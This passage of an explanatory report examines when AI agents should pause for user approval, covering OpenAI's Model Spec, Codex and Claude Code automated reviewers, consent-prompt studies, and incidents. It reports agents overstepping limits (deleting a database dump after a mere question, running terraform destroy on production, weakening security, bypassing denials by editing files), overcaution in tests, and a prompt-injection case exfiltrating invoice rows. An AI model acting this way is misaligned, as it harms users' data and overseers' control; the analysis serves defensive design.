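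Most of these considerations correspond to a term in the rule. Irreversible actions have a high *L*, and bad surprises are outcomes that an informed user would have rejected. In the October 2025 version of the document, OpenAI adds that the model should prefer changes it can undo itself to changes the user would have to undo. Before an irreversible step, the model should consider saving the current state, doing a dry run (a rehearsal that changes nothing) and writing down how to reverse or limit the effects. If the user's goals are unclear, it should limit the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause.

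OpenAI also wants the user and the model to agree beforehand on a scope that sets which side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop for approval. One question at the start can then cover many later steps, so *c* applies only once. For the staging server, the scope might allow any change to test settings but require approval before the server accepts outside connections. The scope should not be so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions, since this could teach them to approve everything automatically and so lower *d*, although OpenAI gives no figures for this effect.

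The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec appeared on 29 October 2026. According to the changelog described in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it clarifies the guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals, and moves the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects to the "user" level. The side-effects guidance used to be at the "root" level, which no user could override. Users can now override it explicitly, so a developer who is tired of questions about a throwaway server could tell the agent to stop asking. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but reports a response from Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

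The new version comes closer to the idea of an informed user. GPT, as the document now calls the model, should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and should ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives where needed. thezvi quotes a passage telling it to consider how the user might respond to "relevant information" and "overlooked consequences", which is close to estimating *p*. Under the same passage, the model must not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A high *p* is therefore a reason to inform the user or propose a test account, but it does not entitle the model to refuse on the user's behalf, even where the calculation favours refusal.

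A single fact can change whether the model should proceed or ask. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new version in which a user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's regular invoices below $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change from one month to the next, the model should still stop, because fraudsters often begin by requesting such a change. Suppose that one ordinary invoice in 10,000 is fraudulent. With *d* at 0.8, asking about a $5,000 invoice prevents an expected loss of 40 cents, which is less than the cost of the interruption. If new bank details raise the chance of fraud to one in five, asking prevents an expected loss of $800. The user's permission still stands, but the user gave it without knowing about the new account.

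CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the updated guidelines, as with the October 2025 version.

### Pausing when something is missing

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) ask whether the conditions for the next step are met, rather than weighing costs. If not, the agent should make an "informed abstention", in which it holds the next tool call, names what is missing and takes a specific step to resolve it.

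An agent can face three kinds of gap before it acts. A specification gap means the request lacks a necessary detail, such as which backups count as old, and the agent should ask only for that detail. A verification gap means the agent is relying on something it hasn't confirmed, such as whether another backup can be restored. It should run one limited check, then continue or hand the decision to a person. An authority gap means the next step would have a large effect and the user hasn't clearly approved it. The agent should prepare everything, state what it will do and what will change, and wait for approval.

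This approach is easier to apply than the expected-cost rule because nobody has to put a number on the harm from a data breach. It also gives the agent a way to handle uncertainty, whereas the rule gives only a yes or no. But it can miss the most important case here. A user who writes "turn off the login on the staging server" has named and clearly approved the action, so there may be no authority gap. If the user has forgotten about the customer records, an agent that looks only for approval will go ahead. The value *p* covers this case because it concerns what the user would want if they knew about the records.

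Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the idea with seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel administration and server management. In 120 tasks, something was missing, so the agent should have paused. The other 24 supplied the missing item, so the agent should have completed them. Each model worked under three conditions: no policy on pausing, written instructions to pause, and software checks that intercepted each tool call. These checks looked for missing details, confirmed the state of the system and used a separate model to judge whether the user had approved the action. Results for four models are below. The first number in each pair is the percentage of hazardous tasks stopped, and the second is the percentage of safe tasks completed without needless friction.

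| Model | No policy | Written instructions | Software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 / 79.2 | 83.3 / 4.2 | 90.0 / 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3 / 70.8 | 77.5 / 79.2 | 90.0 / 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 / 91.7 | 63.3 / 83.3 | 87.5 / 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 / 29.2 | 75.8 / 8.3 | 90.0 / 79.2 |

A cautious model was not necessarily good at telling hazardous tasks from safe ones. Without written instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped about seven in ten safe tasks, yet it stopped fewer hazardous ones than GPT-5.4-mini. With written instructions, GPT-4o stopped almost everything, including tasks the user had explicitly approved, and completed only one of 24 safe tasks. The same kind of instructions led GPT-5.4-mini to stop more hazardous tasks and fewer safe ones, so a developer cannot know how such instructions will affect a model without testing them on it.

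The software checks stopped the largest number of hazardous tasks for all seven models, and usually also let through more of the safe ones. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, completing 75.0% of safe tasks with the checks and 91.7% without them. There were only 24 safe tasks, so each one changes a model's completion rate by about four percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

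Hazardous tasks also outnumbered safe ones five to one in the test, whereas most steps in a working day are harmless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 steps are hazardous and GPT-4o with the software checks performs as it did in the test. It would stop 9 of the 10 hazardous steps, but also hold up about 82 of the 990 harmless ones. Roughly nine in ten interruptions would then be needless, which is how *d* starts to fall. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that developers can adjust this balance by making the approval check stricter or looser, but their results compare three set-ups and do not show how much safety a looser check would lose.

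### When the agent's estimates are wrong

The most serious problem with the expected-cost rule is that the same agent estimates the risk and decides whether to ask about it. An agent that does not realise the staging server is public will use the figures for the laptop. It will correctly calculate from them that a question would cost $4.45 and prevent only 32 cents of loss, so it will go ahead without telling the user, even though asking would have been worth thousands of dollars.

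This is probably common. In the skill tests described earlier, most agents that acted unsafely had not noticed the danger, and an agent that doesn't notice a danger will estimate *p* and *L* as near zero. The errors also multiply, so an agent that underestimates both by a factor of ten underestimates the value of asking by a factor of a hundred.

The errors may also lean towards going ahead. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use the term "compliance bias" for the incentive to proceed when the agent lacks the information or approval it needs. They trace it partly to human raters who prefer confident answers during training, and partly to benchmarks that score only completed tasks. Some benchmarks for web agents give the same score of zero to an agent that stops and one that leaks a user's credit card details. Such a benchmark sets *L* in the rule to zero, so asking a question can never be worthwhile.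 However, the results for Claude Opus 4.6 show that a model can err in the other direction.

The rule also has a gap, because *L* includes losses to customers but *p* depends only on what the user would want. If a developer knows that the records are exposed and does not care, *p* is near zero, and an agent following the rule would go ahead however large *L* is. The agent therefore has to treat harm that a user knowingly imposes on other people as a possible ground for refusal.

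### Fixed lists of actions that always need approval

Because agents can estimate risk badly, a developer or employer can list actions, such as switching off authentication or deleting backups, that the harness must always ask the user about, whatever the agent thinks of the risk. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian favour this for high-impact actions because a model can misjudge what is sensitive, an attacker can persuade it that a dangerous step is routine, and where to draw the line is often a legal or business decision. OpenAI argues more generally that explicit rules can make up for a model's limited judgement and for how little it usually knows about the user's situation.

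A list of actions that require approval doesn't distinguish between a login change on the laptop and one on the public server. If four in five login changes are harmless, as in the earlier example, four in five of the agent's questions about them are unnecessary, and the user may be approving them by habit when a dangerous one comes up. Long lists make this worse. They also take work to maintain, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian warn that a company whose agents use hundreds of services would need experts with the authority to set a policy for each.

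Lists also have gaps. A harness that prompts the user before running a command to disable the login may not do so when the agent disables it by editing a configuration file. In the study by Jha and colleagues, GPT-5 agents weakened the security of network connections while working around ordinary errors, and few people writing a list would think of every such workaround.

A list works better if it requires a check before a question. When an agent tries to switch off a login, the harness could test whether the server accepts outside connections and look up whether it holds real data. It would allow the change only if it confirmed that the server did neither. Otherwise, including when it couldn't tell, it would ask the user. Whether the user hears about the risk would then no longer depend on the agent's guess, and a developer working on a laptop would not see the question. The list should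 be short and cover mainly steps that nobody can undo and steps that let outsiders in. For everything else, the agent still has to rely on its own estimate.

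## What a user's instruction authorises

A user's explicit request to turn off a login doesn't always authorise the risk this creates. The user may not know what the change will expose, or may be accepting a risk that falls on somebody else.

### Four kinds of authorisation

Suppose a developer writes, "Turn off the login on the staging server until five. It has customer records on it, so open it to the office network only." The developer has named the exact action and knows its effect. If managing that server is part of their job, the agent should go ahead without a warning, because a warning would only repeat what the developer wrote. The agent must still keep to the limits in the message and report any effect that neither of them expected.

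A developer who writes "Turn off the login on the staging server so I can test" has specified the action exactly but may not remember that the server holds customer records. If that fact could change their mind, the agent should tell them before it acts. If they read it and still want the login off, they have made an informed decision, and the agent should stop arguing. A user's experience is poor evidence that they already know the fact. A senior engineer understands what an open login does but may not have heard that a colleague copied the customer database to this server last week.

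A user who writes "get the tests passing" has named only a goal. The request covers ordinary means, such as changing the code, but not an open login, which the user has not considered. The agent should look for a safer way and, if there is none, ask the user about that specific step.

The request to delete the old backups is partly loose, because the agent decides which files count as old. Anthropic gives a similar example from its internal incident log. A user said "cancel my job," and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Before deleting the backups, the agent should show the user which files it has picked. Reading the list takes a few seconds and makes the request exact.

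Some users have no right to accept a risk, however well they understand it. A contractor who asks an agent to open a client's server may know exactly what is on it, but the risk falls on the client and its customers, so a fuller warning wouldn't give the contractor the right to accept it. The agent should use a method that doesn't expose them, wait for approval from someone entitled to give it, or refuse.

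### How Codex weighs risk against authorisation

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for the automated reviewers that judge whether a user has authorised an action. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands in a sandbox that limits which files they can change and whether they can reach the network, and it must request approval to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting in which a second Codex agent answers these requests in place of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the first agent is optimised to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

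The reviewer weighs an action's risk against how clearly the user authorised it. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes four levels of risk in the default policy. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead where the policy allows them, high-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always denies critical ones. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company uses the same approach for its own staff.

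The categories the reviewer should block include "broad or persistent security weakening". Switching off the login on a single staging server for an afternoon is arguably neither broad nor persistent, so an explicit request would probably be enough to authorise it. Leaving the login off indefinitely is persistent, even though the command may be the same. If the agent schedules the login to come back on, it shortens the exposure and gives the reviewer evidence that the change is temporary.

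Another category is destructive action with a significant risk of irreversible damage. That would cover deleting the last good backup, but probably not deleting a spare copy. To tell the two apart, the reviewer has to determine whether another copy can be restored. It can read the results of the agent's earlier commands and run its own read-only checks, though OpenAI notes that it rarely runs such checks.

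Auto-review examines only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. If the backups are in a folder that the agent can already change, the deletion can run without review. The agent can also switch off a login without review if it can do so by editing a file in the project.

When the reviewer denies an action, the agent receives the reasons and an instruction from the harness not to pursue the same result through a workaround, but to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. The user can open a list of recent denials and approve one of the actions. That approval covers one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can deny it again if the policy does not let users overrule that type of denial. A user who thinks the policy is wrong can change it in their settings, unless their employer has set one that takes precedence.

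### What approval can lift in auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode has two kinds of rule for blocking actions, which Anthropic's configuration guide calls soft and hard denies. A user's intent can override only the soft ones. A soft deny blocks an action unless a listed exception applies or the user's message "directly and specifically describes the exact action". Asking the agent to "force-push this branch" therefore authorises a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of a project's code, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not.

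The only built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user cannot authorise such an action by telling the agent to go ahead. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, they have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This extra step makes an impulsive approval less likely, but the user may still not understand the risk.

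The rules most relevant to the login and the backups are soft. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the reviewer by default blocks the agent from disabling tests that guard login checks, running a command with an option that turns off a safety guard, or opening a tunnel that makes a local service reachable from the internet. It also blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and from deleting stored resources that the agent did not create and the user did not name.

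A user can lift these blocks by naming the action, so "turn off the login on the staging server" would probably be allowed even if the server held customer records. But the hard deny would block sending the same records to an outside service. Strangers may end up with the records either way, but the built-in rules are much stricter about sending data out than about opening access to it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, agents were also much better at recognising outgoing data than widened access.

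The reviewer doesn't check edits to most files in the project folder. If an agent disables the login in a settings file, the review may not happen until the agent runs a command to put the change on the server.

Several of the deletion rules depend on whether the reviewer can tell what will be deleted. If an agent tries to force-delete a whole folder whose location appears only in the output of an earlier command, the reviewer blocks the deletion until the user names the folder or the agent writes the location into the command. It also blocks the agent from clearing a shared cache by age or by a pattern in the file names. The agent has to know whose files it is clearing, even though clearing caches may be safer than deleting backups.

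### What a reviewer can know about consent

Auto mode's reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the output of its commands. Suppose the agent inspects the staging server, finds customer records and warns the user, who replies, "Yes, turn the login off." The reviewer sees the reply and the command without the warning, so it can check whether the user named the action but can't tell whether they knew its effect.

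Anthropic lets users and employers list sensitive systems in the settings, which gives the reviewer some of the missing facts. Without such a list, the reviewer treats a server as a sensitive target if its name contains "prod" or "production". A staging server's name probably would not contain either. A developer can also set up a small program that attaches a note to a command's result for the reviewer to read.

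Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the reviewer so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic's engineers tried including those messages and the command output, the reviewer became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. The Codex reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and usually the relevant command output, so it could detect that a warning came before the user's approval. But Trębacz and colleagues report that, in adversarial tests, both human and automated attackers misled it into approving commands.

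It is difficult to judge what a user has authorised. Anthropic tested auto mode's reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its authorisation, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to a force-push. Earlier approval of a similar action doesn't count as consent either.

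| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent learns from a block | The reviewer's reasons | Usually only that the reviewer blocked the action |
| What the user can do next | Approve that exact action for one retry, which the reviewer may deny again | Name the action or approve a retry. For a hard deny, leave auto mode or run the command |
| Repeated blocks | The harness stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | The harness returns to permission prompts after 3 in a row, or 20 in total |

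If an agent learns only that the reviewer blocked a command, and not why, it may be unable to tell the user which risk the reviewer saw. The user can then name the action and lift the block without knowing what the command would expose.

### A question taken as permission

In December 2025, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that its agent had deleted a database dump, a file containing a copy of a database. By the user's own account in *Agent deletes critical files without confirmation* (IAmX, 2025), they had asked whether any changes were no longer needed and could be deleted. The agent took this question as permission and deleted the file, which was 16 MB and, going by its name, about two months old.

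The user had asked for information and had not authorised any deletion. Their wording suggests they were thinking about code changes rather than copies of data. Anthropic's rules for auto mode address this kind of mistake by treating "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction. The Cursor agent should have answered with a list, pointed out that one item was a database dump, and said whether it had found another copy. The user asked for much the same in the report, and also wanted the agent to get explicit confirmation before deleting each file or category of files.

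The user may also have believed that the settings already prevented this. They had chosen an option that lets only listed commands run without approval, and had listed none that delete files. But by their account, the agent deleted the file directly rather than through a terminal command. A forum reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, pointed to a separate setting that stops the agent from deleting files. A user can therefore require approval for one way of deleting files and leave another open without realising it.

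### When an earlier warning does not cover a later step

In February 2026, Claude Code ran a command that deleted the production database of Alexey Grigorev, who founded the online course community DataTalks.Club. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev's own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes a longer chain of events that began when he rejected the agent's advice.

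Grigorev was moving a second website to Amazon's cloud service. He already managed his course platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Claude Code advised him to keep the new site separate. He added it to the existing setup instead, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Terraform uses a state file to record what it has created. On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev worked from a new computer and forgot that this file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing platform and started building everything again. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

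While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with one that described the live course platform. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything the state file describes, because this would be cleaner than removing the duplicates one by one. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with the automatic snapshots, the backup copies Grigorev expected to restore from. He recovered the data about 24 hours after the deletion, when Amazon's support staff found and restored a snapshot that he could not see.

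The agent's earlier advice covered only the general risk of mixing two projects, where a change to one could damage the other, and not this command. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, could judge that general risk. Following the advice would probably have prevented the loss. But the later command was so dangerous because the state file described the live platform, and that became true only when the agent unpacked the archive, after it had given the advice.

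That change required a new warning. Terraform can list what a destroy command would delete before running it, and the list would have included the production database. The agent should have shown Grigorev that list and waited for an answer, however many times he had already rejected separate setups.

Grigorev's two accounts differ on whether he authorised the command. In the post-mortem, he says the agent announced it and he did not stop it. In Rootly's interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he had told the agent not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything, but when it later suggested the destroy command, he thought it made sense. According to Rootly's summary, he approved it. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission checks, so no reviewer examined the command.

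The difference would matter under auto mode's current rules. The reviewer blocks `terraform destroy` by default, and Anthropic also tells it to enforce any limit the user states, such as "don't touch production", until the user lifts it in a later message. If Grigorev only failed to object, both blocks would have remained. If he had typed a clear agreement that named `terraform destroy`, the reviewer might have allowed it, even though he mistakenly believed the command would delete only duplicates.

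Grigorev blames himself and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, but the agent still had a duty to disclose the risk. The database held two and a half years of homework and projects, and some students were still working through a course. The students had no say in whether to keep the setups separate or save a few dollars a month.

### Deferring after a warning or refusing

An agent has good reason to give one clear warning and then do what the user asks. OpenAI's Model Spec takes this approach, as described earlier. The user often knows things that the agent cannot check. For instance, what look like customer records may be invented test data. A user who has weighed a risk to their own work is entitled to take it, even for a small benefit. And if the agent refuses, the user can still switch off the login without it.

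This argument is strongest when the user will bear the loss. Customers whose records are on the staging server never see the warning, so they haven't agreed to the risk even if the developer has. One option is for the agent to refuse any action that puts third parties at risk.

Applying that rule strictly, though, would stop much ordinary work. Most business servers hold somebody's data, and a company has to let some of its staff make decisions about those servers. An administrator who briefly opens a server to the office network may slightly increase the risk to customers while acting entirely within their role. The agent should consider whether the user's role covers the decision and how much risk the action adds for other people.

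For the public server with customer records, the agent should first offer a test account or invented records in place of the real ones. If the user still wants the login off, the agent should ask whether the person responsible for the customer data has agreed. The agent often cannot verify the answer, and a careless user may just say yes. But the question may help an honest user realise that the decision belongs to somebody else, which a warning about the danger might not do.

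The agent has grounds to refuse if the owner of the system has forbidden the change, or if the action would break a legal duty such as a court order to keep records. It should also refuse if the exposure is serious, no safer method would work, and nothing suggests that the user has the authority to accept that exposure. It should refuse too if the user knows that customers will probably suffer and doesn't care, a case the expected-cost rule doesn't cover.

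An agent can refuse one step without abandoning the task. It can leave the login on and run every test that works with a test account. It should tell the user which tests it could not run, so that the user can ask someone with the authority to decide whether to turn the login off.

Employers can spare the agent some of this judgement by setting rules in advance. In Codex, a company's policy takes precedence over a developer's own. Anthropic warns that in auto mode a developer's personal exception can override an organisation's soft deny, so a company that wants to stop developers opening servers that hold customer data needs a hard deny, which prevents the reviewer from approving the action in that mode. To block specific commands in every mode, the company can add a deny rule to the permission settings it manages.

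### When to raise a settled matter again

Once the user has made an informed decision, the agent should not repeat the warning at each step needed to carry out that decision. Turning off the login might involve editing a settings file, restarting the server and running the tests, but all three steps follow from one decision. Repeating the warning for each would add to alert fatigue without telling the user anything new.

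The agent should raise the matter again when the facts behind the user's decision change. A user may have agreed to leave a server's login off because the server held only test data, and the agent then finds real customer records on it. Or the user may have let the agent delete old backups, and the agent then discovers that the newest one does not restore. The agent should also raise the matter if the exposure lasts longer than the user agreed to, as when the login was to be off until five and is still off at six.

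An agent can decide whether to continue by checking whether the earlier warning still describes what is about to happen. If it does, the agent can continue. If not, it should tell the user what has changed and, if the next step could do serious or irreversible harm, wait for a new decision. Repeating the advice about separate setups before every Terraform command would probably have done little for Grigorev, but a message that the state file now included the live database would have given him a reason to stop.

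Permission to override a block can reasonably be narrower than this. Codex limits such an approval to one retry of one action, so the agent can't apply it to similar actions. Applying that limit to warnings would interrupt the user at every step, but an automated reviewer can recheck an action without involving the user. Anthropic's auto mode reuses an approval for a network address until new content enters the conversation, then checks the address again.

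The agent also needs a record of what the user decided. When a user states a limit in conversation, auto mode does not save it as a rule, and the reviewer looks for it in the conversation each time. An instruction such as "don't touch production" can disappear during a long task, because the harness may condense earlier messages to make room. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for limits that must hold. For other decisions, the agent can keep a note of what the user agreed to and why, for example "login off until five, test data only, office network only". If the agent finds customer records on the server in a later session, it can then tell from the note that the agreement no longer applies.

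## What a warning or confirmation request should say

Many permission prompts show only a command and a choice of buttons. A user who clicks "Yes" may not know what the command will expose or what other consequences it will have.

### What a command leaves out

Suppose the harness holds the login change and shows this prompt:

> Allow this command? `sed -i 's/LOGIN=on/LOGIN=off/' staging.env && restart staging-web`

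A developer can tell from the command that a setting will change and a program will restart, but not whether the server accepts connections from the internet or holds customer records, since the command would look the same on a laptop with invented data. The user has to judge what other people will be able to do, possibly for weeks, after the command finishes.

Even the immediate effects of a command can be hard to read from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one of its examples, a user asks Codex to replace a word in a file and gets a request to approve a shell script that begins by checking whether the file exists. In another, an agent runs `cargo build`, an ordinary command for compiling a program, and the prompt shows only that command. But the project contains a malicious package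 that reads the user's SSH key, which can give access to other machines, and changes the user's command-line settings.

Sometimes an action is dangerous because of earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only. The agent follows instructions hidden in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the request doesn't show that the file contains what the user said not to send.

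### What prompts show in practice

Wang and colleagues sorted the approval prompts in their survey of agent products by how much they tell the user.

| What the prompt shows | Examples | What the user can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing about the action | ChatGPT Actions, Manus by default | Very little |
| The raw command | Claude Code by default | What will run, if they can read commands |
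| The command and why it is risky | Gemini CLI, when an agent wants wider permissions | Why the harness stopped to ask |
| A file before and after the change | Claude Code, for file edits | Exactly which text will change |
| A plan | Devin | The general approach, without each step |
| A summary that opens to show detail | GitHub Copilot's agent mode | The main point first, then the detail |

Most approval prompts in daily use show the raw command on a single line. Products mostly keep fuller displays for file edits and plans, which come up for approval less often. Even a before-and-after view can leave out the important fact. If the agent turns off the login by editing a settings file, the user sees "on" become "off" but does not learn who can then get in. The survey describes these designs from public documentation and does not measure how well people decide with each one.

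A prompt should also make clear what the approval covers, including how long it lasts and how to end it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. After they let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, read or delete files in a folder, they found no way to withdraw that permission inside the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions still had it when reopened. A user who approves access for one clean-up may therefore leave a second risk behind, because the agent can still read or delete files in that folder if the session is reopened.

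Users can't rely on the absence of a prompt either. Michael and Roesner set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and Claude still created an email draft without prompting them. When they asked why, its explanation was that it had inferred permission from their request.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Participants said that much of an agent's activity was unclear to them. They understood what they could inspect, such as outputs and changed files, but were less sure about what they couldn't see. They judged requests by the scope and risk of the action, how well it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and where it was running. A request that shows only the command gives users little of this information.

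Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make it clearer whether an action can be undone and let users say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. A "No" to the login command could mean "not on this server" or "find another way to test". An agent that takes it to mean only "not that command" may switch the login off by editing a file instead.

### The facts a user needs

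The table lists seven things a user needs in order to decide, and where an agent can find each of them.

| What the user needs | Login | Backups |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | The server and setting that the pending command will change | The full list of files that the command will delete |
| The consequence | A connection attempt from an outside address | A trial restore of the newest backup |
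| Who could exploit it, or what nobody could restore | The firewall rules and the data on the server | The dates that no other working copy covers |
| How long it lasts | The time set for the login to come back on, if any | Usually for good, unless the storage keeps deleted files for a while |
| How to undo it | The previous setting and the command that restores it | Another copy, if one exists |
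| A safer alternative | A test account, or invented data | Caches, old logs or cheaper storage |
| What the agent has not checked | For example, whether the server stores passwords for other systems | For example, whether the company must keep the files by law |

The agent should state the specific consequence, such as "anyone on the internet will be able to read the customer records", rather than "this may pose a security risk", which applies to almost any change to a server. It shouldn't add a probability unless it has evidence for the number. The percentages used earlier to illustrate the expected-cost rule were invented, but a user who saw "1% chance per day" in a prompt would reasonably assume somebody had measured it.

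The last row matters because users may take silence as reassurance. If an agent mentions that the server is public and doesn't mention passwords, the user may conclude that it looked for passwords and found none. One sentence about what it did not check prevents this. The agent should mention only gaps that could change the decision, since a long list of everything it didn't check is hard to act on.

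### What browser warnings showed about design

Research on web browsers established that a warning's design affects whether people heed it. Some of the evidence came from small laboratory studies, such as one by Egelman and colleagues in 2008, in which 60 people encountered simulated phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. The sites fooled 90% of the people who saw a version of Internet Explorer's warning that did not interrupt them, but none of those who saw Firefox's warning, which did.

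*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to browser warnings in ordinary use, because participants in a laboratory may feel safe or want to finish the task. It analysed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome displayed in May and June 2013. When the browser could not verify a site's identity, users continued past 33.0% of Firefox's warnings and 70.2% of Chrome's.

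Design does not explain the whole gap. Differences in which sites triggered warnings could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also saved users' exceptions, while Chrome warned them again on every visit. Continuing past a warning was not always a mistake, because many warnings were false alarms caused by badly configured sites.

The first of three detailed findings useful for agents concerns where to put the important fact. Chrome named the specific problem in the main text, and users continued past 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate (the site's proof of identity) and 81.8% of those about an untrusted issuer. Firefox named the problem in a second dialog, where users went ahead at much the same rate whatever the problem was. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" for further explanation on only 1.6% of warnings, and no Firefox user in the data opened "Technical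 Details". If an agent puts the fact that the server holds customer records behind a "More information" link, most users will probably never see it.

Extra clicks did little to deter people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome's warnings about malicious software took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed them more often. A second "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor substitute for telling the user what will happen.

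Of the Chrome users who continued past an identity warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, which is enough time to read only a few words. The message should therefore start with the consequence.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger study

Hossain and colleagues tested what an approval request for an AI agent should contain. They designed a screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger around four principles. The screen restates the user's intent by quoting their original instruction. It shows the exact action, including the tool, the file and the recipient, and the system checks again if any of these change after the review. It states the combined consequence of the pending action and the relevant earlier steps. It also links each claim to the recorded events behind it and marks any missing evidence.

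In the invoice example, the reviewer learns from the statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that it would go to the auditor if sent. The statement doesn't identify this as a violation, so the reviewer has to compare it with the instruction at the top of the screen, "summary totals only".

The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, with 20 using each of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions about proposed actions involving email, shared documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the proposals broke the user's stated restriction.

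The first interface was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also gave the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps in time order. The ledger contained the same facts as the full log, so comparing the two isolates the effect of organising the facts.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
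|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger. The second difference is uncertain. After adjusting for the type of task and other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimate it at −7.9 points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The ledger may have prevented many more unsafe approvals than the log, made no difference, or done slightly worse.

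One sentence may also be too short to explain a complicated history. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the ledger.

The ledger gave people better information, but they took about twice as long to decide as with the conventional prompt, rated the work as considerably more demanding, and approved fewer legitimate requests. The expected-cost rule shows when the ledger is worth using. In the study, the share of unwanted actions that a question stops, *d*, was 0.45 for the conventional prompt and 0.758 for the ledger. The share of wanted actions that users decline, *f*, was 0.083 for the conventional prompt and 0.142 for the ledger.

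With the invented costs used earlier, the fuller request would reduce the expected loss that remains after asking about the public staging server from $7,150 to about $3,140, and would add only about $1.50 in wrongly declined work. For the office server with test data, it would prevent about $3.10 of additional loss but add about $2.60 in declined work, and the longer reading time could easily cost more than the remaining $0.50. A detailed request is therefore worthwhile for serious risks, while a sentence or two is enough for small ones.

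These rates may not hold in ordinary work. Half of the study's proposals were malicious, while an agent's user may approve harmless steps all day. The participants were probably also more attentive than most users, since they spent a median of 16.3 seconds even on the conventional prompt, far longer than the Chrome users who continued past a warning almost at once. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

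The results apply to the login and the backups only by inference. Every unsafe request in the study broke a restriction that the user had stated, so a reviewer could identify it by comparing the consequence with the instruction. A developer who asks for the login to be turned off has stated no such restriction. Quoting their instruction back would only confirm that the agent is doing as it was told, so only the statement of the consequence can show them the risk. The study also did not test whether it helps to tell people how long a risk lasts, how to undo the action or what safer alternative exists. The argument for including these details is based on what the user has to decide.

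### Recorded facts and fluent summaries

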